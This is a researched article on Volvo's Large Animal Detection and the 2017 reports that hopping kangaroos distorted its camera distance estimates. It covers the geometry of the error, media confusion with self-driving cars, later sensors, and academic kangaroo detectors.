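# Volvo's Large Animal Detection and the hopping kangaroo, 2017

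## What Volvo built to detect animals, and what it said about kangaroos, 2011 to 2016

In June 2017 David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo Car Australia, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) that a hopping kangaroo threw off the distance readings of the company's Large Animal Detection, which warns a driver of a big animal ahead and can brake for it. Other outlets, including the BBC in *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, reported the remark as a story about self-driving cars. But the cars involved, the 2017 S90 saloon and XC90 sport utility vehicle, needed a human driver at all times. By then Volvo had been talking about animals for six years and about kangaroos for four.

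### How the car detects an animal

Large Animal Detection is part of City Safety, Volvo's umbrella name for the functions that warn a driver of a collision and apply the brakes. A radar in the grille detects that something is ahead. A camera in the windscreen works with the radar to show which way it is moving, and supplies the image from which the computer identifies it. Jim Nichols, a communications manager at Volvo, said in Schmitz's *Man or Moose?* (2016), an article for the American site Cars.com, that the computer checks the image against a database of thousands of pictures of pedestrians, cyclists and, new with the 2017 models, large animals. "Database" is probably shorthand, because Volvo's engineers spoke of training the system, which suggests that the software learned from the pictures and doesn't look them up one by one.

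In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, explained why the car needs to identify an object that its radar has already detected. A pedestrian and a flying plastic bag can be hard to tell apart, and Volvo did not want its cars braking for bags. As a result, the car may not brake for an animal its software has not learned to recognize, even if the radar detects it clearly.

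According to a Volvo Cars factsheet of September 2016, once the computer has identified a large animal, the car warns the driver with a light, a sound and a pulse of the brakes. If the driver then brakes too gently, the car adds pressure, and if the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself. The automatic braking can cut the car's speed by up to 15 km/h for animals. *Subfunctions for City Safety*, part of Volvo Cars' manual for the V90 estate, gives figures of 45 km/h for pedestrians and 50 km/h for cyclists. It also states that the animal function mainly softens impacts at higher speeds and works best above 70 km/h. If the driver did nothing, a car doing 110 km/h would still hit the animal at about 95 km/h, with about three quarters of its original energy.

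Volvo put more emphasis on the system's speed. In a 2015 press release, Volvo Cars said the computer reacts 0.05 seconds after detecting an object, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a human. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 37 metres in 1.2 seconds and 1.5 metres in 0.05. But the two times aren't directly comparable, because the computer's time excludes detection, while the human's, according to the Australian version of the release carried by AutoDeadline, is the time an attentive driver needs to notice a danger and then brake. The Australian version also says the system reacts in half the time a human does, although 0.05 seconds is one twenty-fourth of 1.2. It says the system processes 15 images a second, which would make the gap between images longer than the claimed reaction time. In CarsGuide's *What's up Skip?*, an undated article from around 2014, Magnusson gave a figure of about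 0.5 seconds. That agrees with "half the time" and is the more believable number for the full sequence from seeing an animal to braking.

Volvo was fairly frank with owners about when the software could fail to recognise an animal. *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, a page of Volvo Cars' 2017 S90 manual, states that the function needs the clearest possible body contours, a view of the animal straight from the side and a "normal pattern of movement". Its example pictures show animals standing still or moving slowly. A warning below them states that the system may miss small animals, such as dogs and cats, and large animals that are partly hidden, face towards or away from the car, contrast little with the background, or run or move quickly. At night the animal has to be in the beam of the headlights.

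The line about running animals applies to all species, so the manual did not promise buyers that the car would brake for a galloping moose or a kangaroo at full hop. It is harder to tell what Volvo meant by a normal pattern of movement. The manual also uses that phrase in its entries on cyclists and pedestrians, without defining it in any entry, and the only large animals it names are moose and horses. If "normal" means the way those two walk, it is unclear whether a kangaroo could ever qualify.

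### Moose first

Volvo chose which animals to detect at the start of the project. It announced the project in June 2011, the date on Volvo Cars' *Video that shows how Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions* (2011). In the accompanying release, *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals*, Andreas Eidehall, a technical expert in active safety, said that the work had been going for just over a year and built on the pedestrian detection that Volvo had introduced in 2010. A team had spent an evening driving very slowly along a trail in a safari park, filming the moose, red deer and fallow deer that came to eat fodder laid out there.

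Moose accounted for only about 7,000 of the roughly 47,000 accidents with wild animals in Sweden in 2010, but they came first because of the danger to people in the car. A moose commonly ends up on the front of the car and its windscreen. In a background paper of July 2013, Volvo Cars put the risk of severe injury in a collision with a moose at over 70 per cent at 100 km/h, and said it was significantly lower if braking brought the impact speed below 70 km/h. Ranking animals by the risk to people in the car is sensible if the aim is to save lives, and it places the smaller kangaroo further down the list, regardless of how many kangaroos drivers hit.

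In February 2013, Hakan Abrahamsson, a vehicle line director at Volvo, was in Adelaide to launch a hatchback. The system was still a prototype, but he said in GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013) that it would "of course" be able to detect kangaroos. He said this was a matter of mapping what they look like and calibrating the system to tell the difference.

Magnusson was less casual when he spoke to CarAdvice. The interview is undated, but its writer takes Magnusson's forecast of a launch "within three years" to mean before mid-2016, which places the conversation in mid-2013, a few months after Abrahamsson's. Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Group Reveals World-class Safety and Support Features* (2013), released on 5 July, fits that date, because Volvo was having foreign journalists try its upcoming safety systems that summer.

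Magnusson said the first version would not detect kangaroos. Adding them was one of his team's hardest jobs and would require footage of real kangaroos in their natural environment. The software would have to handle both their appearance, perhaps including a joey as well as the adult, and their hopping. He pointed out that pedestrians stay on the ground, and said of kangaroos, "If they jump, you have to take that into account" in the image processing. He had therefore identified jumping as a problem for Volvo's camera software four years before Pickett's interview. He did not explain why it was a problem, but he thought it could be solved. He also thought Volvo should sell an incomplete system rather than hold it back. He had ruled out heat-sensing infrared cameras, partly because of their cost and partly because they lose accuracy in heavy rain.

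By the time Volvo launched the new XC90 in Sweden, Magnusson sounded more confident. CarsGuide reported from the launch that two engineers had gone to Australia during the previous 12 months and brought back hours of kangaroo footage. Magnusson said Volvo was sure it had the technology to detect a kangaroo, standing or moving, but still had to work out what the car should do in response, and when. He talked of full braking that would slow a car from, say, 110 km/h to 70 before impact. That is a reduction of 40 km/h, compared with the 15 km/h that Volvo later gave for the production cars. He said technology that could avoid kangaroos and other animals was still a few years away.

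Some of the difficulty applied to other animals too. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, said in Smithsonian magazine's *Will Driverless Cars Mean Less Roadkill?* that predicting what an elk will do next was "beyond state of the art". A car could only extrapolate roughly from the animal's present position and speed. Coelingh was talking about future driverless cars, but a driver aid with a radar and one camera could hardly do better, and its extrapolation would be wrong if it had misjudged the animal's position.

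### How many kangaroos drivers hit

Volvo took on kangaroos because of the number of collisions. Its 2015 release gave a figure of over 20,000 strikes a year, costing more than A$75 million in insurance claims, from the National Roads and Motorists' Association (NRMA), an Australian motoring organisation. The strike count was probably out of date, since CarAdvice had given the same NRMA number two years earlier as a count of claims lodged in 2009. The cost looks sound because it comes to about A$3,750 a claim, close to the average of nearly A$4,000 that the insurer SGIO reported for kangaroo claims in PropertyCasualty360's *Aussie auto insurers tally kangaroo wombat claims* (2009).

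In 2017 the BBC printed two collision totals in one article, more than 20,000 in a picture caption and more than 16,000 in the text. It credited the NRMA with the lower total and with the statement that kangaroos make up 80 per cent of animal collisions. Both of those figures closely resemble data from the insurer AAMI. Martin reports in *AAMI reveals hotspot for animal collisions* that AAMI studied some 20,000 animal claims from 2016 and found kangaroos in 80 per cent of them, or about 16,000. If the BBC's lower total came from that study, the NRMA's figure of 20,000 counted only kangaroos, while AAMI's counted animals of every kind.

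The 90 per cent figure also comes from AAMI, from a year earlier. Xinhua's *Kangaroos cause more road crashes in Australia than all other animals* (2016) reported that kangaroos accounted for 88 per cent of almost 20,000 claims made in 2015, wallabies for 6 per cent and wombats for 3 per cent. The 88 per cent was rounded to "nine out of 10". SiliconANGLE's *Volvo's self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia's kangaroo* (2017) mistakenly gave the figure as almost 90 per cent of road accidents in Australia, when it refers only to collisions with animals.

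The kangaroo share of animal claims also varies by place. NRMA Insurance, an insurer that shares the association's name, put it at around three quarters of more than 8,000 claims in New South Wales in 2008, PropertyCasualty360 reported. South Coast Register's *NRMA says look out for wildlife* gives the insurer's figure for the same state as over 80 per cent. In the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, the share was 90 per cent in 2010, on little more than 450 claims, according to CityNews' *Roo collisions highest*. Mobile World Live's *Kangaroo hop confounds assisted-driving tech* gives a third national total, 15,000 a year, from what the outlet described as the country's largest car insurer.

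Most of these figures come from insurance claims. They leave out drivers who had no cover or didn't claim, and each insurer's figures cover only its own customers, so the true national number could be well above 20,000. Counts based on crash reports are much lower, presumably because few people report a dented bonnet. GoAuto cited just over 10,000 reported crashes involving any animal in Queensland, Victoria and New South Wales between 2001 and 2005, or about 2,000 a year. By any of these counts, kangaroos are not a rare hazard. They are the large animal drivers usually meet on Australian roads, where there are no moose.

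### Tidbinbilla and the 2017 models

At the end of October 2015, a team of Volvo safety engineers went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film how kangaroos behave by the roadside. Volvo planned to use the recordings to develop software that would detect kangaroos and brake for them. The press release is undated on Volvo's own site, but Autocar Pro's *Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research* carried it on 30 October. "First ever" is hard to reconcile with Magnusson's account that two engineers had already filmed in Australia at least a year earlier.

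Magnusson said Volvo needed new material because kangaroos are smaller than the moose, reindeer and cows it had studied in Sweden, and move more erratically. They are also a highway problem, whereas Volvo had built its pedestrian detection for city traffic. CarsGuide gave the radar's range as 100 metres, which a car covers in about seven seconds at 50 km/h but in just over three at 110 km/h. According to PropertyCasualty360, a kangaroo can travel at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), which is nearly 60 metres in those three seconds. A kangaroo that is well off in the scrub when the car comes within range could therefore be on the road when the car arrives.

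Volvo Cars did not say how many animals the team filmed, how many hours of footage it recorded or how often the system detected a kangaroo. There may have been no detection rate to publish. Volvo's headline mentioned tests, but the work it described was filming and observation, and the engineers may not have had any kangaroo software running in the car. The timing may also have mattered a little, since late October is spring in Australia and AAMI's claims peaked in winter, when more people drive in poor light. Without published results, outsiders could not tell whether Abrahamsson had been right that detecting kangaroos needed only calibration, or whether the hop was the harder problem Magnusson had expected.

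About a month later, on 2 December 2015, Volvo Cars unveiled the S90 with large animal detection, which it presented as a world first, for animals "such as elk, horses or moose". The announcement did not mention kangaroos, but Australian coverage did. GoAuto's *Detroit show* (2015) reported that the system could detect different animals depending on the region, including kangaroos "following a period of calibration in Australia". That phrase can mean the calibration was finished or that it was still to come. *Semi autonomous drive in new S90*, in the trade magazine Paint & Panel, said the feature would be very handy for wombats and roos. The claim about wombats is questionable, because the system may miss a dog, according to its manual.

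In the spring of 2016, Nichols told Schmitz outright that Volvo had adapted the technology to each market. In the United States it was mainly for deer and elk, he said, and "in Australia, it's kangaroo". Nichols worked in communications, and nothing Volvo printed about the 2017 cars supports his claim. The factsheet that Volvo Cars issued that September, a month after the S90 was due in Australia, lists moose, elks and horses, standing or crossing slowly with their side to the car. Volvo did warn that specifications could vary by country, so Australian cars may have had kangaroo software that the international documents left out. It seems more likely that Nichols was describing what Volvo planned as if it were already in the cars. When the BBC covered the story in 2017, Volvo was still using the Tidbinbilla footage to develop a system that could detect kangaroos.

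## What Volvo said in 2017, and why a hop can mislead a camera

In June 2017, when the Tidbinbilla footage was about 20 months old, Pickett updated the ABC on Volvo's progress. His best-known remark was that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away", and then "it lands and it looks closer". *Kangaroos steer self-driving cars astray* (Matthews, 2017) carried the remark on 28 June, and many other outlets followed. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, Volvo also told the ABC that it still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos on the road.

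Pickett also made a point about recognition that got less attention. *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future*, in The Truth About Cars, quoted it at length. He said Volvo's software identifies people by how they walk, because their heights vary and some wear coats. A kangaroo is harder to identify because it may be sitting by the road, standing there or moving, and "all these shapes are actually different". Katzowitz's *The Volvo self-driving car is being stymied by kangaroos*, citing the ABC, reported Pickett as saying that Volvo had to start by identifying the animal.

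Most of the coverage added that the system uses the ground as a reference point for distance. That explanation appears to be a reporter's. Moscaritolo, in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Confused by Kangaroos in Australia*, gave it in her own words beside Pickett's quotes, as Matthews did, and Katzowitz credited it to the ABC's website. The ABC's reporter may well have heard it from Pickett, but nobody attributed it to him. Gilboy went further in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, writing that the software gauges distance from where an animal appears to be standing, and that the weakness had gone unnoticed with moose because they stay fairly level as they move. He quoted nobody at Volvo for this, but it is geometrically plausible.

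### How a hop adds distance

A single photograph does not record depth, but a flat road can supply it. The further away a point on the road is, the closer it lies to the horizon in the picture. If the software knows how high the camera sits, it can turn the position of that point into a distance. Stein, Mano and Shashua, in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, worked out in 2003 how accurate such distances could be for a cruise control that keeps its gap to the car in front. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out the calculation. The software finds the bottom edge of the vehicle ahead, where it meets the road, and measures how far below the horizon that edge lies in the image. With y for that measurement, f for the camera's focal length and H for its height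 above the road, the distance Z is:

Z = fH / y

The formula does not need the object's size. It does need the object to be touching a flat road.

Now suppose the lowest point of the object is a pair of feet at height h above the road, at a true distance d. The feet are only H − h below the camera, so in the image they lie f(H − h)/d below the horizon. Software that takes them to be on the road will put that value into the formula as y, and it will get an apparent distance d′ of:

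d′ = dH / (H − h)

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 40 metres away is half a metre off the ground, the kangaroo appears to be about 62 metres away. At 100 km/h the car is 1.4 seconds from the animal, but the software would compute 2.2 seconds. The error disappears when the kangaroo lands. These numbers are illustrative, since Volvo published no algorithm and the camera height and hop height are round guesses.

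The error depends heavily on the height of the hop. At 25 centimetres the same kangaroo would appear to be 49 metres away, and at 70 centimetres, 80 metres. Feet level with the camera would lie on the horizon, where the formula gives an infinite distance. The error also grows in proportion to the true distance, so a kangaroo half a metre off the ground at 80 metres would appear to be 124 metres away. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) shows that the error from a slightly misaligned camera grows faster, roughly with the square of the distance.

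The error in the animal's apparent movement may be worse than the error in its apparent position. If the hop follows the path of a thrown ball, the feet take about a third of a second to rise half a metre, and in that time the car covers 9 metres. The true gap shrinks from 49 metres to 40, while the computed gap grows from 49 to 62. On the way down, the computed gap falls from 62 metres to 31 in another third of a second, an apparent closing speed of about 350 km/h. At 15 images a second, the rate in Volvo's Australian press release, the camera would take about five pictures on the way up and five on the way down. Software that smooths its measurements over several pictures might discard all of these as noise, or lose track of the animal.

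This method can make an animal in the air look too far away but not too near, which agrees with Pickett. But his words would also fit a different mistake. Software can estimate an object's distance by comparing its real height with how tall it looks. A kangaroo's outline is probably shorter in mid-hop, with the legs folded and the body pitched forward, than when it lands. If the software used a fixed height, the hopping animal would again look further away and then closer. Pickett's two points would then be the same problem.

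van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which of these two cues a neural network had learned. They took MonoDepth, which estimates distance from single pictures, and pasted cut-out cars into road scenes. When they moved a car up the picture without shrinking it, the network put it further away, by slightly more than it should have. When they shrank the car but left its lowest point where it was, the estimated distance did not change at all. The network even placed pasted triangles according to their lowest points. Nobody had programmed a flat-road rule into MonoDepth. It had picked one up from its training pictures, and Volvo's trained software could have done the same without any engineer choosing it. The evidence goes only so far, because the experiment covered a single network trained on a single collection of road footage, and Volvo's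 software may have worked differently.

The assumption also causes errors with ordinary traffic. In *Improved and efficient inter-vehicle distance estimation using road gradients*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked at cars driving on a different slope from the car behind. A car climbing a hill appears higher in the picture than it would on a flat road, so the formula gives the wrong distance. In a video with a steep uphill stretch, correcting for slope reduced the typical error from 13.9 metres to 6 metres.

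Correcting for a hop is harder. At night, some systems detect cars by their headlamps, which are also off the ground. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) notes that the designers of these systems assume a fixed height for the lamps and raise the imaginary road surface to match. This works because headlamps stay at about the same height, so it would not suit a hopping kangaroo's feet. In its application, Mobileye proposed steadying the estimate with a dimension that stays constant, such as the width of a car or the height of a pedestrian, whose width changes as they turn. Mobileye included animals among the objects the method could cover, but a kangaroo has no obvious dimension that stays the same from sitting to hopping.

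A shadow might help because it stays on the road when the animal jumps. Stein and colleagues used the shadow under a car to find the car's bottom edge. They calculated that with the sun at 45 degrees, the error is no larger than the gap between the car and the road. For the kangaroo in the example, the error would be at most half a metre instead of 22 metres. But kangaroos are most active around sunrise and sunset, according to NRMA advice reprinted by the World Economic Forum, and shadows are then long, faint or missing.

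Circumstantial evidence links Mobileye's method to Volvo's cars. The parts supplier Delphi (2014) announced that the XC90 would carry its RACam, which combined a radar, a camera and the software to merge their data in a single module, and could brake for animals, among other things. PR Newswire's *Reverse Costing of Delphi RACam Radar and Camera System* (2016) identified the module's video-processing chip as Mobileye's EyeQ3. The module fits behind the windscreen, so descriptions that place the 2017 cars' radar in the grille may have carried over from older Volvos. None of this establishes how the chip's software judged the distance to an animal.

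### Why the radar did not correct the error

A radar measures distance directly by timing an echo, whether or not the target's feet are on the road. Volvo Cars had used radar to measure distance in an earlier version of the system. The Truth About Cars reported in one article both that radar measured the distance and that the system used the ground as its reference. If radar measured the distance, a hop should not have mattered. Volvo did not explain the discrepancy, so any explanation is inference.

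The radar echo may have been too weak. In *Measurements of deer with RADAR and LIDAR for active safety systems* (2015), Buller, Sherony and colleagues used a 76 GHz radar, the same band as Delphi's, to record white-tailed deer standing, feeding, walking and running. The same team's *Statistical Models of RADAR and LIDAR Returns from Deer* (2016) gave an expected radar cross-section of about −14 decibels relative to a square metre, which means a deer typically returns as much signal as an ideal reflector of 0.04 square metres. Individual readings ranged from the equivalent of one square centimetre to ten square metres. If kangaroos are similar, the radar might have lost the animal for moments at a time, leaving the software with only the camera's estimate. A weak echo would not itself produce wrong distances, though.

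The software may instead have failed to match the readings from the two sensors. Sensor fusion, which combines camera and radar readings into one estimate of what is ahead and where it is, has to determine which readings belong to the same object. In the example, the radar would report something at 40 metres and the camera a kangaroo at 62. A cautious program could treat these as two objects, an unidentified one nearby and an animal further off, and brake for neither. In that case an accurate radar reading would not help, because the camera's error would stop the software from using it.

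Or the car may have had the right distance but not used it, because it doesn't brake until the camera has recognised the animal. *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, a page in Volvo's manual, promises a warning and braking only "in some cases". This explanation has the best support, since it fits Magnusson's remark about plastic bags, and Pickett put identification first. But it explains only what Pickett said about shapes. A mismatch between the sensors seems to explain better what he said about distance. The same car could have had both problems.

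Pickett worked for Volvo's Australian company, and the engineers had come from abroad to film. They may also have noticed the effect while running experimental camera software on the recordings, perhaps without radar. If so, a finished car might have behaved differently.

### McCann's reply

Kevin McCann, the managing director of Volvo Car Australia, responded to the story in The Guardian, saying that Volvo had brought its engineers to Australia to gather data on how kangaroos move and behave. Tracy, in *Kangaroos are proving too stealthy for Volvo's self-driving systems*, quoted him as saying that any company working on autonomous cars would have to do "the same developmental work", and that the process was fairly long. SiliconANGLE reported that he expected the problem to be solved by 2020 and had pointed out that a driverless car did not yet exist.

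McCann also said that Volvo called the work "small animal detection", not kangaroo detection. This is an odd name if he meant Large Animal Detection, the function already in the cars. He may have meant a separate project. If so, the 2017 cars were never meant to detect kangaroos, and Pickett was describing a flaw in unfinished software. That would fit Volvo's printed material, which omitted kangaroos, but not Nichols's 2016 claim. Matthews, however, placed the problem in the S90 and XC90 themselves. One remark to a newspaper is not enough to establish which reading is right.

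McCann's forecast is less definite than it sounds. Katzowitz and ITS International both tied 2020 to the arrival of Volvo's driverless car, while Engadget's *Volvo's self-driving cars are thrown off by kangaroos* gave 2021 as the year Volvo hoped to have one on sale. McCann was predicting that the problem would be solved in time for a car that did not exist, not promising an update to people who had bought an S90.

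### How a driver aid became a self-driving car

Volvo contributed to the confusion between its driver aid and self-driving cars. McCann defended the driver aid by talking about autonomous cars, and Pickett said the problem would not slow the introduction of self-driving cars, according to Mogg in *Volvo's driverless-car engineers face a kangaroo conundrum*. About a year earlier, Coelingh had told Smithsonian magazine that autonomous cars would hit fewer moose because they would drive more slowly and identify the animal sooner. Volvo also had self-driving cars on the road. AutoTrader.ca's *Kangaroos Confuse Volvo's Autonomous Cars* (2017) mentioned autonomous XC90s in Gothenburg, so the same model name referred to both an experimental vehicle in Sweden and an ordinary family car in Australia. Several reports also quoted Rita Excell of the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative, who listed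 unsealed roads, unmarked highways and road trains (lorries with several trailers) as further obstacles.

Other outlets then made the connection much stronger. *Self-driving Volvos Out-Smarted by Kangaroos* (2017) described City Safety itself as self-driving technology and said Volvo had been testing it in Australia since October 2015, the month of the filming trip. AutoTrader.ca reported that Volvo had been testing self-driving systems there since early 2016. The Truth About Cars described a self-driving fleet on lonely outback roads, and Tracy wrote that Volvo's "fully autonomous vehicles" could not detect kangaroos. On 8 July, CleanTechnica's *Kangaroos Are Confusing Volvo's Self-Driving Vehicle Tech In Australia* (2017) quoted Engadget, which had quoted the ABC, and concluded that kangaroos had to some degree hamstrung Volvo's self-driving tests.

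The reported duration of the research also grew. Mogg wrote that the researchers had arrived at Tidbinbilla 18 months earlier. Moscaritolo wrote that they had spent all 18 months at the reserve, which is hard to reconcile with Volvo's announcement of a team travelling there to film.

The Australian site CarShowroom did better in *Kangaroos Continue To Confuse Volvo* (2017), which said that kangaroos were confusing Volvo's driver assistance systems and treated self-driving cars as a later stage, when the problem would matter more.

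A 22-metre error would matter more in a car without a driver, because the car would have only its own sensors and the error could decide whether it brakes in time. In an S90 the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and the most the car could do was warn and take 15 km/h off the speed. The harm from a bad reading would be a late warning or none. A driver who had already seen the kangaroo would lose very little. But by Volvo's own figure a person needs about 1.2 seconds to react, so a driver who first heard the warning 40 metres from the kangaroo, at 100 km/h, would have a quarter of a second left for braking.

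## Kangaroo detection in cars from 2018 to 2026

Volvo does not appear to have announced a working kangaroo detector by 2020, when McCann expected the problem to be solved, or since. Its manuals have changed little. In August 2026, Volvo Cars' V90 page *Detection of obstacles with City Safety* still had the 2017 warning about large animals that run or move quickly. Its later S90 page, *Detecting obstacles with assistance during collision risks*, has much the same warning.

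These pages are weak evidence about Volvo's newest models. The V90 is the estate version of the S90 and shares its technology, so its manual could stay the same even if Volvo's engineers had made progress on other models. A carmaker also has legal reasons to keep a warning after the software improves.

### Lidar on the EX90

Volvo came closer to solving the distance problem by using lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. In 2022 it announced the EX90, a large electric SUV with a lidar on the roof, eight cameras, five radars and 16 ultrasonic sensors. Volvo said the lidar could detect pedestrians up to 250 metres away. A car doing 110 km/h takes about eight seconds to cover that distance, compared with just over three seconds for the earlier radar's 100-metre range.

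If a kangaroo in mid-hop were 40 metres away, lidar would measure about 40 metres, whereas the ground-plane calculation gave 62. Radar could also measure the distance correctly in 2017, at least when the echo was strong enough. Lidar adds a detailed outline, which Volvo Cars describes as a precise three-dimensional estimate of an object's shape and size. Because the outline and the distance come from the same sensor, the software has less need to match a kangaroo in the camera image with an unidentified radar echo, a step that may have been the problem in 2017.

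Pickett's other complaint, about recognition, would still apply, because the software must learn a kangaroo's changing shapes whether it uses laser points or pictures. The 250-metre figure was for pedestrians.

In 2025, Volvo started building the EX90 and its sister model, the ES90, without lidar, for the 2026 model year. Volvo Cars' *EX90 and ES90 vehicles without lidar* gives customer demand and a limited supply of the hardware as the reasons. Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* also reports a legal dispute. Luminar, the lidar supplier, sued after Volvo made the sensor optional, and Volvo then ended the contract, accusing Luminar of failing to meet its obligations. Volvo Australia told Smy that the cars already in stock, including 30 to 40 ES90s, would be the last with the sensor. MotoringNZ's *EX90’s LiDAR-less state set to stay*, from March 2026, reports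 that the New Zealand distributor thought the lidar was unlikely to return.

Volvo maintains that the cars are just as safe without lidar, but Smy noted that the company had not explained how removing it affects particular functions. The newest Volvos again rely on cameras and radar to detect kangaroos, as the 2017 cars did, though they have more of both and much more computing power. They may well judge a hopping animal's distance correctly, but Volvo does not seem to have published a test that would show whether they do.

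### Warnings passed between cars

On 26 August 2026 Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert, which can warn drivers when another car has detected a large animal on or near the road ahead. Volvos have shared hazard warnings over the network it uses since 2016, and more than a million cars have activated that network. The company said the alert would be available in the EX60, EX90 and ES90 in Europe, the United States and Canada, but did not mention Australia.

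With a shared alert, the 2017 distance error would hardly matter to drivers in the cars behind. A driver warned of an animal half a kilometre ahead will slow down even if the reported position is off by 22 metres. The warning would also come early enough to be useful, unlike one that sounds 40 metres from the kangaroo.

But the first car still has to recognise the kangaroo before it can pass on an alert. The alert also depends on an equipped car having passed recently, and on a country road at dusk there may not have been one. Even if there was, a kangaroo that was beside the road a few minutes ago may have moved.

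### Academic detectors

Researchers at Australian universities had begun working on kangaroo recognition before Pickett's interview. At the University of Queensland, Zhang, Wiliem and colleagues wanted to automate wildlife surveys. For *Detecting Kangaroos in the Wild* (2015), they gathered footage in several Queensland national parks during 2013 and cropped an initial 1,900 images. Their software looked for a kangaroo using one coarse template for the whole body and smaller templates for its parts, which could shift within limits.

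This method missed animals when the pose or an obstacle hid some of the parts. The researchers therefore sent doubtful cases to eight more classifiers, one for each direction a kangaroo might be facing, and detection improved markedly. The need for eight illustrates Pickett's point about shapes. They then ran the detector on 4,000 frames from four places and found that kangaroos were much more active at night than by day. This is a problem for a car whose camera can detect an animal at night only if it is in the headlights.

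A group at Deakin University worked specifically on cars. In *Kangaroo vehicle collision detection using deep semantic segmentation convolutional neural network* (2016), Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi used a neural network that labels an image pixel by pixel.

Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi followed with a fuller test two years later, in *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (2018). They had too few labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic, so they made artificial ones. They animated computer models with motion-capture recordings of kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, with most emphasis on hopping, and placed the models in four simulated road scenes. Virtual sensors about 1.5 metres above the ground, roughly the height of a car's camera, recorded the models from 10 to 50 metres away.

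The result was 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel stores a distance instead of a colour. The researchers added noise to imitate real sensors, and kept 5,000 images from separate scenes for testing. They also took more than 250 real depth images of kangaroos at night and used none of them in training. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the kangaroos and raises fewer false alarms.

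| Detector | Artificial images | Real images | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patterns with a conventional classifier | 54.5 | 20 | 4 |
| Neural network, 5 convolutional layers | 89.3 | 54.7 | 17 |
| Neural network, 13 convolutional layers | 92.1 | 86.2 | 9 |

The larger network did well on real kangaroos for one trained only on artificial images. The smaller network was less than three points behind it on the artificial images but more than 30 behind on the real ones, so the artificial test alone would have made the two look nearly equal. The conventional method, similar to earlier detectors for deer and moose, did badly on both. Its speed can't be compared with that of the networks because it ran on an ordinary processor and they ran on a graphics card.

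A hop would not have caused this detector to misjudge distance in the way Pickett described, because the depth images already contained the distances. Saleh and his colleagues chose depth images partly because they considered distances from a single camera less reliable. They scored only whether the software found the kangaroo and did not test whether a car could have braked in time. At 110 km/h, a car covers 50 metres, the longest distance in the simulation, in 1.6 seconds. At nine images a second, the car would travel 3.4 metres between images.

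The researchers took the real images with a Microsoft Kinect, a games-console sensor designed for use across a living room, so the animals were probably only a few metres away. A highway system would need to detect kangaroos at least ten times farther away.

The 2018 paper also repeated the headlines' mistake by citing the BBC's story as evidence that kangaroos were causing problems for highly and fully automated vehicles on Australian roads.

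More recent research addresses kangaroo detection less directly. *SydneyScapes* (Lyu, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) provides 756 carefully labelled street images because driving software needs Australian data for training and testing. The images come from Sydney and surrounding cities, but kangaroos are mainly a hazard on country roads.

The closest recent result for an in-car detector is for deer. Puppala (2025), in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles*, used a thermal camera and reported 88 to 92 per cent accuracy in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras achieved less than 60. The system alerted the driver within a tenth of a second of detection and could send the warning to nearby vehicles. Magnusson had rejected infrared partly because it loses accuracy in heavy rain, but Puppala found that thermal imaging remained effective in varied weather. The system's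 main weakness was that the camera's resolution was too low to detect distant animals. A thermal camera might help detect kangaroos at dusk, but a single one does not measure distance. If the software estimated distance from the animal's feet, a hop would still make the estimate wrong.

### Tesla, Waymo and ANCAP

Evidence on how other makers' cars handle kangaroos is mostly anecdotal. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect a Hopping Kangaroo?* (2021) described two incidents involving Tesla's driver assistance. A video of the first showed the car stopping fully for a small kangaroo that had leapt into the road and paused there. In the second, another owner's car did not stop in time, and its headlight was damaged. The successful stop is weak evidence that the system can detect a hopping kangaroo, since the animal was standing still in front of the car.

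Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, has had a longer trial in kangaroo country. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) reported on his University of Queensland team's daily use of a Model Y in Queensland. They recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to step in or the system showed an important limitation. The problems he described included some at school zones, level crossings and roundabouts, but none involved animals.

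That is not evidence that the car can handle kangaroos, because Zheng did not say whether it had encountered any. He was describing recurring problems, so he might have left out even a serious failure with one animal. He did find that the system mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, although they move very differently. A car that mistook a kangaroo for a slower animal could make a similar error, predicting a position the kangaroo had already left.

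Nick Pelly, director of engineering at Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, acknowledged that kangaroos and Sydney's narrower streets would require significant retraining of its software, according to Libatique in *Waymo in talks to test driverless taxis on Sydney roads*. Waymo's cars carry lidar, so he was probably more concerned with recognising kangaroos and predicting their movements than with measuring their distance.

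Waymo has since pursued its plans without publishing anything obvious about kangaroos. Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia* reported that the company had asked the federal transport minister for a confidential briefing on its 2026 plans. In November 2026, *‘Like Victorian drivers’* (Mulcrone, 2026) still described Australia as a target for expansion. If the company starts with taxis in central Sydney, it may gain little experience of kangaroos there.

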